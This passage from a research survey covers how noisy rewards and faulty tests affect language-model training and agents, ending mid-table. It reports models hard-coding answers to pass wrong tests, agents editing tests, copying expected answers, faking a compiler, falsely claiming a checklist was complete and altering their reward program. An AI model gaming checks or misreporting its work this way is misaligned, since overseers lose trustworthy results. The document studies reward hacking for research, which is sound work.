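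A plausible reason for this difference is that separate errors give different rewards to outputs that should get the same one. If all 16 outputs in a group are right, reversing the whole group still gives them all the same reward, so training pushes none of them up or down. With separate errors at 10%, there is an 81% chance that at least one right output gets a wrong reward, and training then pushes that output down. These mistaken pushes have no consistent direction, but they add noise to the updates. Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation. The average signal does not explain the difference, because in the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, separate errors at p = 0.2 leave a right output with an average advantage of about 0.63, slightly more than the 0.6 under whole-group errors.

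In another experiment, judge models replaced the tests, reading the code and predicting whether it would pass each one. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and ended at 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, which suggests that the smaller judge's main weakness was approving incorrect ones. The cause remains uncertain because there was only one run per judge, and each judge graded a different model's outputs.

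### Evidence that wrong rewards do more harm

Random errors are not always so mild. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5 7B's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a delay in learning could become a permanent loss.

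Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem because they reject the right answer every time. On a question with a wrong key, *t* is zero, so J is negative if the model ever gives the answer in the key. A positive J across the whole dataset hides these negative values.

Some earlier experiments suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset in which every key was supposed to be wrong and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original comparison had failed to recognize equivalent answers. After removing these keys, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, and did no better than a model rewarded only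 for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over five benchmarks.

The wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them. During training, it earned about two and a half times as much reward with these keys as with correct ones. Its answers also became less varied, and when given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

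These results do not contradict those of Plesner and colleagues, because a model cannot learn errors that change each time a problem comes up.

### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so they should have produced no gain. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gain was much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition set newer than the model.

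One explanation for the gains from random rewards is *clipping*, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates may therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to reason in code, which often helps. Other researchers have objected that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and have found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

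Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training on uninformative rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

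Differences in set-up make the studies hard to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so a small change in wording can shift the starting score. Some of the apparent improvement during training may therefore come from the model learning a better format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. Two versions of an OLMo 2 model changed by different amounts even when they trained on the same outputs and the same random rewards. Training on random tokens also had a very different effect when a mathematics instruction came with them. This fits the view that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has if something in the prompt points towards it.

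Researchers still dispute the cause, but a Qwen model that improves on an old mathematics benchmark after training with a poor check may have learned nothing from that check. A fair test needs a second run with random rewards, as well as other models and newer problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

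Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by what they do to the growth of the true reward. Their analysis rests on how strongly training pushes each output up or down. In the simplest version of their model,

push on an output = its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

A common output can therefore receive a much larger push than a better but rare one. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The model moves towards the mediocre output. Once it almost always gives that output, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output is so rare that training barely changes the model.

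If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the best output is the only one above the average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

| Error in the reward | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful | Training moves towards the bad output |
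| A bad output gets a middling reward and is more common than the best one | Harmful | Training can stall at the bad output |
| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless the output is one of the best | Training pushes the output down |
| An output that the model almost never gives gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time | Its low probability makes the push tiny |
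| A mediocre output gets a low reward and is more common than the best one | Helpful | Training doesn't stall at the mediocre output |

Whether a false approval is harmful depends on the model as well as the check. Approving a particular wrong answer may be harmless if the model almost never gives that answer, but harmful if it often does.

Shang and colleagues studied partial credit by asking Qwen3 1.7B for responses that met two conditions, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each condition, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one condition was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easy one with partial credit, but it learned both with the stricter reward. When the conditions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions in which partial credit worked and the strict reward failed.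 A reward for the share of tests passed, as in COBALT, carries the same risk if some tests are much easier to pass than others.

The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact updates. They also mostly assume that raising the probability of one output does not directly affect the probability of similar ones. If a mediocre output resembles the best one, learning it may help the model find the best one. For example, learning to write a nearly complete median function might help a model write the complete one.

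The theory is also hard to use for choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure that ignored errors likely to be harmless usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *t* and *f*, a simple formula removes the average error from the reward. The verdict v is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the corrected reward is

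(v − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, an accepted output receives a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one receives −0.29. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a correct output and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as the true rewards. When *t* and *f* are close together, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies random variation.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to agents that do desktop tasks by clicking and typing. Few desktop programs report whether a task is complete, so a vision model judged this from the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system. They used a third of these, with known outcomes, to estimate the model's error rates, and the rest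 for training. The table shows success rates on three separate benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

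Even the raw verdicts improved every result, which fits the theory for a judge with positive J. The correction added 1.4 to 8.5 points, but the results come without confidence intervals or repeated runs.

It is not obvious why the correction helped so much. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by a constant, so accepted runs still earn more than rejected ones by a fixed amount. For an agent that trains on one operating system, this mainly changes the size of the updates. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe an earlier correction method as effectively a change in learning rate. In group relative policy optimisation, the formula has no effect if it is applied before the advantages are computed, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancel it. Methods of this kind therefore correct the advantages instead.

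The more basic limit is that the formula uses averages. In the median example, the complete and incomplete functions both pass the tests, so their rewards are equal both before and after correction. Zhu and Kang gave one correction method the true error rates of their wrong answer keys, and the method still did not consistently improve results. With real checks whose errors are closer to random, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points in one study and up to 6.7 in another.

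The error rates also have to come from outside the training run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a developer can observe during training is not enough, in general, to detect the wrong answers that a check accepts. Rates estimated from a labelled sample can also go out of date, because a proxy may become less accurate as the agent changes.

### One verdict for many steps

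An agent that acts over several turns often gets one reward at the end. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the usual method applies this reward to the whole run. Suppose a customer-service agent takes eight steps and refunds the wrong order on the fifth. If a judge reads the polite closing message and approves the run, all eight steps get the same positive advantage, including the mistaken refund. If the judge instead rejects a run in which every step was right, training discourages all of them.

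Even when a run is judged correctly, some of its steps get the wrong credit. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed run may contain many useful actions, which get the same negative advantage as the eventual mistake. *BranPO* (2026) makes the same criticism for agents that search the web, where a later choice can make a run fail after a good start.

Over many runs, random errors in the verdict shrink the credit for each step without changing its direction. If a step raises the chance of success by five percentage points, it raises the chance of acceptance by 5 × J points. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, J is 0.7 and the increase is 3.5 points. The effect of one step was already small compared with the variation between runs, and detecting the smaller effect equally well takes about twice as many runs. More runs do not correct systematic errors. A step that makes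 the final screen look finished without finishing the task earns credit whenever it fools the judge, which is one way agents learn to cheat.

Guessing which steps deserve credit may not help. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) found that, without new information, spreading the final reward evenly worked better than concentrating it on steps that seemed important. A program that detects database changes can supply some of that information, but it cannot assess steps that only read or search. Judging each step separately would fill this gap but would add the judge's errors at every step.

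Zhu and Kang provide some direct evidence from training over several turns. Their agents wrote a database query, saw the result and refined the query, and earned a reward if the final version returned the same data as a reference query. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected the 372 that had errors. Depending on the model, agents trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The models had 32 to 685 billion parameters, so the errors harmed large models too. The experiment had no single-turn version, so it does not show whether the extra turns made the damage worse.

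## How following imperfect feedback makes answers worse

Wrong feedback can spoil an answer within a single conversation, without any training. If a test wrongly gives the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3, an agent with a correct median function can pass the test by changing the function to return the upper of the two middle numbers. The function then gives the wrong median for most lists of even length.

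Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking*. An agent may exploit a faulty test on purpose, but in this example it simply trusts one.

### The first demonstrations

In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, February 2024), a language model revised tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic as a side effect. This account comes from the summary in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024).

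Pan, He and colleagues asked whether quality could also fall on the criteria that a judge was scoring. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. Each essay went through five revisions. The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score. Three human graders scored each version with the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

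The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the revised essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, the human scores either stopped rising after one revision or later fell.

A third set of scores helps locate the cause. These scores also came from GPT-3.5 with the same rubric, but this grader saw one essay at a time and none of the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the model could grade these essays about as people did when it read each one on its own.

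The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see, giving each model either one or three. The judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores when both models saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one model saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though that model saw more of the conversation than either did in the one-round setting. Each setting had only 23 essays, so a smaller gap could still have existed.

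Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of the same model share weaknesses and so drift towards essays that both overrate. The third grader had the same weaknesses and was not misled, so shared weaknesses can only be part of the explanation. The judge may also have given higher scores for changes that followed its own advice, but the experiment did not test this.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but those rose in the later revisions instead of falling. Two old models are too few to show that the problem fades as models improve.

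### Correct programs and wrong tests

Hidden tests can show fairly clearly whether a program has become worse, whereas essay quality is partly a matter of taste. Chen and colleagues, who developed the COBALT training method, used 184 programming problems with four public tests each. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests and left the other two unchanged. If the correct outputs were 5 and 8, the altered tests expected 8 and 5, so a correct program would fail both.

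After each attempt, the model saw the result of one failed public test and revised its program, up to eight times. It could not edit the tests. A correct program failed only the altered tests, so any failure the model saw after writing a correct program was misleading. The table shows accuracy on the hidden tests, none of which were altered.

| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
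|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained with COBALT | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with COBALT | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |

All six models ended less accurate than they started. On the first revision alone, the number of correct programs fell by 12% for Claude and 13% for GPT-5. The models may also have fixed some wrong programs on that turn, so they broke at least this share of the correct ones. When the tests were unaltered, Claude's accuracy kept rising over the turns, so revision itself did not cause the drop.

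GPT-5's accuracy fluctuated, from 71.4% after one revision to 79.7% after two and 73.4% after three. The model tended to revise its answer to pass the latest test, then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude was more likely to compound its mistakes, and by the eighth revision it had lost about a quarter of its starting accuracy.

An agent that submitted its program only when all four public tests passed would do even worse. No correct program can pass the altered tests, so every program it submitted would be wrong.

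### What the models changed

To see how the programs went wrong, Chen and colleagues collected revisions in which a model had just seen an altered test and changed its program to pass it. The new program also had to pass the public tests that were still correct, which excluded most programs that were simply broken. They sorted 50 examples by hand into three kinds of error and had GPT-5 classify the full set. GPT-5 agreed with them on 47 of the 50.

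*Hard coding* means adding a special case for the tested input. In one problem, the program had to check whether a number is prime, and an altered test expected "True" for 0. The model added a line that returned "True" for 0.

In *logic overfitting*, the model adds a rule that looks general but comes from an incorrect test. One task involved rearranging the numbers from 1 to N. A test with the input "2 2" wrongly expected "1 1", so the model added a step that shifted all the numbers until the smallest was 1.

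In *semantic drifting*, the model changes the meaning of the task. In one problem, a shopper can steal items while the cashier is busy scanning others, and the program has to find the least he must pay. In the test case, scanning took no time, so he could steal nothing and had to pay the full 111, but the test had been altered to list 0 as the correct answer. The model rewrote the program so that the shopper could leave without paying for anything, and the program then returned 0 for every input.

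Semantic drifting was the most common error for most models, making up 40% to 70% of the total. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models treating the failed test as a sign that they had misread the problem, then looking for a reading that would make the expected output correct. That is often a sensible response to a failed test. The drift is also hard for a user to notice, because the new program can look like a reasonable solution to a slightly different problem.

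Training increased the number of these errors. The researchers next tried to remedy this by including wrong tests in the training data, and the table also includes the resulting models.

| Model | Hard coding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
| Trained with COBALT | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| Trained with COBALT and wrong tests | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
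| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| Trained with COBALT | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
| Trained with COBALT and wrong tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

Qwen3 8B became the exception to the general pattern after ordinary COBALT training, when half of its errors were hard coding. This is probably because the tests in its training data were meant to be correct, so passing the test it saw rarely had a downside.

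These totals overstate the growth in harm. Qwen3's count rose almost fourfold, but its loss over eight revisions rose only from 10% to 12% of its starting accuracy. For R1-Distill, the count tripled while the loss shrank from 17% to 12%. A special case makes a program wrong for one input, which the hidden tests may not include. Shifting the numbers in the rearrangement task had no effect on valid inputs. A model that keeps switching between two versions also adds to the count with each switch. GPT-5 made 879 such revisions on only 30 problems, while Claude made 698 on 57.

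### Adding wrong tests to the training data

COBALT trains on stored conversations, so Chen and colleagues could add misleading feedback without generating new ones. They swapped expected outputs in the training problems, ran the last program in each stored conversation on the altered tests, and replaced the original result with the new one. The reward still came from correct hidden tests, so the model earned it by writing a correct program despite the feedback. The altered conversations added 6,894 examples to Qwen3's training data.

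With the added data, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, even though half of the public tests were wrong, whereas without the data it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. The number of errors fell from 855 to 85. R1-Distill benefited less. Its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 44.1% on the first revision but had dropped to 40.3% by the eighth, compared with 35.3% without the added data.

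Accuracy on clean tasks changed little. Qwen3's accuracy on LiveCodeBench after eight revisions fell from 38.0% to 37.4%, while R1-Distill's rose from 31.2% to 32.3%. Both models did slightly better with the added data on the original problems, which had no altered tests.

How Qwen3 responded to feedback changed more. The table shows how often its next program passed the test it had just seen. A problem counts as solvable here if at least a quarter of the sampled conversations included a correct program.

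| Problems | Test shown | Without wrong tests in training | With wrong tests in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Correct | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| All | Wrong | 15.4% | 2.1% |
| Solvable | Correct | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Solvable | Wrong | 13.5% | 1.6% |

On solvable problems, the model learned to resist wrong tests and still followed correct ones almost as often as before. The drop in following correct tests was on hard problems. The researchers read 50 conversations in which the model had not followed a correct test, and found that it had usually tried to and failed. In nine conversations where it never solved the problem, it suspected that the correct test was wrong. Part of the drop may also be an artefact. A model that has just broken its program to satisfy a wrong test can easily pass the next correct test by undoing the change. The retrained model resisted more wrong tests, so it had fewer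 of these easy cases.

Training and evaluation both used swapped outputs, so the model may have learned to recognise this particular fault. The result may not carry over to a mistaken critique or a subtler error in a test.

### Accepting correction and defending a right answer

An agent that never changes its answer can't be misled by wrong tests, but it also can't learn from correct ones. How much an agent should trust a failed test depends on how often the tests reject correct programs, which the failure message doesn't show. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that its program is right, and the tests reject 80% of wrong programs. If they reject only 1% of right programs, a failure should lower the agent's confidence to 19%, and it should look for a bug. If they reject 20% of right programs, its confidence should fall only to 83%, and it has good reason to suspect the test.

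An error rate near 20% is realistic for tests that agents write themselves. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks rejected a correct program on 15% to 27% of the tasks and accepted a faulty one on 18% to 35%.

Instructing a model to keep its answer under pressure also makes it reject good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then told them that several other models agreed on a different answer. The most protective prompt raised the share of right answers that the models kept by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but lowered the share of wrong answers that they corrected by 15.3 points. Another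 prompt, which told the models to change their answer only for a reason they could name, raised the first share by 4.9 points and lowered the second by 10.7. A prompt can make a model more or less willing to change its answer without giving it any information about which answer is right.

Newer models show the same conflict. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models questions with a suggested answer that contradicted their own, and half of the suggestions were right. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted far fewer suggestions from sources described as reliable, such as a textbook or a tool (27% against 98%). Prompts that warned the models only about users also made them less receptive to reliable sources.

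The models that Shapira and colleagues tested seemed to defer to the user's wrong suggestion because they treated it as evidence and gave it too much weight, although people often explain this kind of deference as a wish to please the user. When the models were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, the suggestion influenced them about as much as before.

Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less responsive to real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep right answers when a user objected without giving evidence. After this training, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned on a fact-checking task fell by 32.9 percentage points. The share of wrong answers it corrected when given real evidence also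 fell, by about 50 points.

Training on both skills together helped, but one of them still failed to improve in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In one successful case, on questions about obscure people and things, this training cut the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up right answers after seeing evidence by 46.9 points and raised the rate at which it corrected wrong ones by 13.5 points. The two skills therefore do not have to conflict, and the results for Qwen3 8B on solvable programming problems also suggest this.

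### Evidence that can tell the two cases apart

A model can get such evidence by solving the problem again. Hussain and Nielbo asked models to reason through each question before answering. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, the models kept 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and corrected 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. Reasoning did not help in subjects that depend on recall. On difficult science questions, which the models usually got wrong, it made them keep more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones. Solving the problem again seems to help only when the model is likely to reach the right answer.

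*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that models also need enough tokens to reason. Lee challenged every answer from small models, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", so the challenge carried no information. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones, and the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and gave up 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

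Even so, when challenged at the longer length, Qwen3 4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. A model's confidence is therefore an imperfect guide to when it should keep its answer. Lee also adjusted the model's internal activations to make it keep its answers. When the model had no room to reason, this stopped it from giving up right answers but also prevented nearly all of its corrections of wrong ones.

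When a program's output differs from what a test expects, an agent can work out the correct output from the task description rather than from the code. The description of the prime-number task says that a prime must be greater than 1, so the test that expected "True" for 0 was wrong. This is less useful when the description is vague, because the test may then be the best evidence of what the user meant.

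An explanation gives the model more to examine than a bare claim does, but a false explanation can be persuasive. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this with Qwen3.5 27B on questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. The advice was either a bare claim that another participant had chosen a certain answer or the same claim with an argument. In half the conditions shown here, the model also saw its own earlier solution.

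| Earlier solution in view | Advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers lost after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Claim only | 80.2% | 27.6% |
| No | Claim and argument | 95.0% | 40.2% |
| Yes | Claim only | 23.3% | 1.9% |
| Yes | Claim and argument | 71.4% | 20.5% |

Seeing its earlier solution made the model keep that solution, whether right or wrong. When given arguments, the model again made most of the corrections it had stopped making, but a persuasive false argument still made it give up a fifth of its right answers. Most agents see their earlier attempts, so they may be more resistant to claims without arguments than tests on fresh questions suggest.

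The source of the feedback also matters. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, models followed a source more often when the prompt said it had been accurate in the past. Results from a lookup tool were especially influential, but just a user's claim that the tool had returned the same answer swayed most models nearly as much. Agents also receive failed tests as tool results, which may help explain why models trust wrong tests so readily.

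If passing one test has repeatedly made another fail in earlier turns, as happened to GPT-5, the tests may contradict each other. An agent can also run a failing test on the code from before its changes. If the test fails there too, the agent's changes did not cause the failure, although a test for a new feature should fail on the old code.

Current agents rarely make this check. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where coding agents add features to a project in stages, agents that ended a stage with a failing test usually dismissed the failure. They had first run the test on the starting code in only 23 of 321 cases (7.2%). These agents made the opposite mistake to the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment by ignoring a failure without finding out what it meant.

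If the evidence does not settle the matter, an agent can keep its answer and tell the user about the disagreement. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment could not do this because they had to submit another program each time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents whose user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six replies each, agents running on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never complied without mentioning the contradiction, while OpenAI's Codex and an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without mentioning it every time. Six replies are too few to estimate precise rates, but some current agents can clearly tell the user about a disagreement.

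## How agents come to exploit their checks

An agent can also pass a check in a way the check's author did not intend, for example by writing a median function that only works on the three test lists. This agent passes a valid test without doing the task, unlike an agent that breaks a correct program because it trusts a wrong test.

### The conditions for exploitation

Exploitation becomes more likely when the agent can see or infer what the check accepts, can try repeatedly, and finds a shortcut easier than the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied these conditions by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description. They told the agents to follow the description, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that behaved differently in the tested cases.

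When the researchers hid the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, but they also solved fewer of the normal ones. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate from 33% to 38% on impossible tasks and from 80% to 83% on normal ones.

Agents can still exploit hidden tests if they find the answers elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that copied the expected answers from files left over from earlier evaluations. They scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% after the developers removed the files and the agents' tools. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), where the grader used its own protected copy of the code, agents attempted an exploit in only 38 of 2,912 engineering runs (1.3%), and tampering with the grader never raised a score.

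A model may also need to understand a check before it can exploit it. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible exploitation only in models that could predict, when asked, what the check would accept.

Whether an agent cheats depends less on how hard the task is than on how hard it is compared with the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks but found less. In a large software project, an agent may have to understand much of the code even to cheat, so the shortcut can become harder along with the task.

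### Finding a shortcut by reflecting on rewards

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed that models could find exploits within a conversation that they almost never found in a single attempt. In the main task, a user asks the model whether everything on a checklist is complete before an expensive experiment. The model has not done some of the items it was responsible for. Reporting this honestly earns a reward of −1, while claiming that the list is complete earns 1. After a low reward, the model sees its score, reflects on how to do better and tries again in the same conversation.

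GPT-4o mini never found the rewarded strategy in 10,240 single attempts, but it found it in 2% of 512 conversations with reflection. Extra attempts alone do not explain the difference. Even if the true rate for single attempts were 0.03%, about the highest consistent with none in 10,240, ten independent attempts would find the strategy only 0.3% of the time. The other three models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, started just above zero and reached rates of up to 97%. More capable models tended to find the strategy sooner and more often.

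These models are now old, and the task offered no honest way to earn a high reward. The experiment therefore shows that reflection can uncover a rare exploit, but not how often this happens when honest work can also earn a high reward. Reflection alone failed on the most extreme task, which required the model to change the program that calculated its reward.

McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its highly rewarded attempts at the easier tasks. In two of three training runs that used attempts from conversations with reflection, the trained model occasionally changed its reward program. It never did so after training on single attempts. The training runs were small, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

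More recent models can also learn an exploit from experience. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a series of text games and could see the record of earlier games. They often needed several games to find an exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used an exploit in this setting.

### Exploitation or unfinished work?

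A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may contain an exploit, or it may just be incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The written specification required these combinations, so the hidden tests added no new requirements.

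All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were lower and varied much more. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the *reward hacking gap*. It was larger for less capable models and tended to grow with task size. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points, although program length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

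The clearest exploit was on a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One agent stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs instead of translating them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure used only the visible score, so it chose the fake compiler.

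Such exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected. More often, features worked individually but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not use columns from a joined table. Less capable models produced more failures of this kind, so their larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores probably reflect weaker programming more than a greater tendency to cheat. On *ImpossibleBench*, where a model can pass only by breaking an instruction, more capable models generally cheated more.

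Even honest work should show some gap between visible and hidden scores, because the hidden tests are harder. If 98% of features work and faults are independent, a hidden test that needs five features has about a 90% chance of passing. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the 14.5-point gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its original tests had never covered. The median gap for agents working alone on this task was 55 points.

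When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The agent struggled to meet the additional demands, so missing feedback was not its only problem.

A positive gap between the visible and hidden scores is not enough to establish reward hacking, since the incomplete median function would have one too. The fake compiler is a clear case of reward hacking because its hidden score fell from 43% to zero as its visible score rose.

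The *SpecBench* paper includes an earlier study by the same team that comes closer to measuring this directly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers measured whether the changes also sped up the training of a complete model. In 73.8% of cases, the small program ran faster but training did not. The gap between the share of tasks with a faster program and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These figures don't measure how many agents cheated, because a program may truly run faster but take up too little of the total training time to make a measurable difference.

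### Choosing an optional shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) planted shortcuts in data instead of relying on incomplete tests. Seven agents built prediction models and repeatedly tried to improve their scores on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final models on held-out data where the shortcut no longer worked.

The suite has three tasks. In one, the same people or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up an individual's past values. In another, the public test contains near copies of training examples. Both also have a real pattern to learn. In the third, the labels are random, so the honest result is finding no pattern.

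The basic instructions prohibited agents from using the public test's answers except through the scoring program. In half the runs, the researchers added a validity rule to warn agents against several shortcuts, including overlapping individuals and duplicates. Two judge models decided whether each submission was reward hacking, and the table shows the average rate at which they found it.

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
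|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
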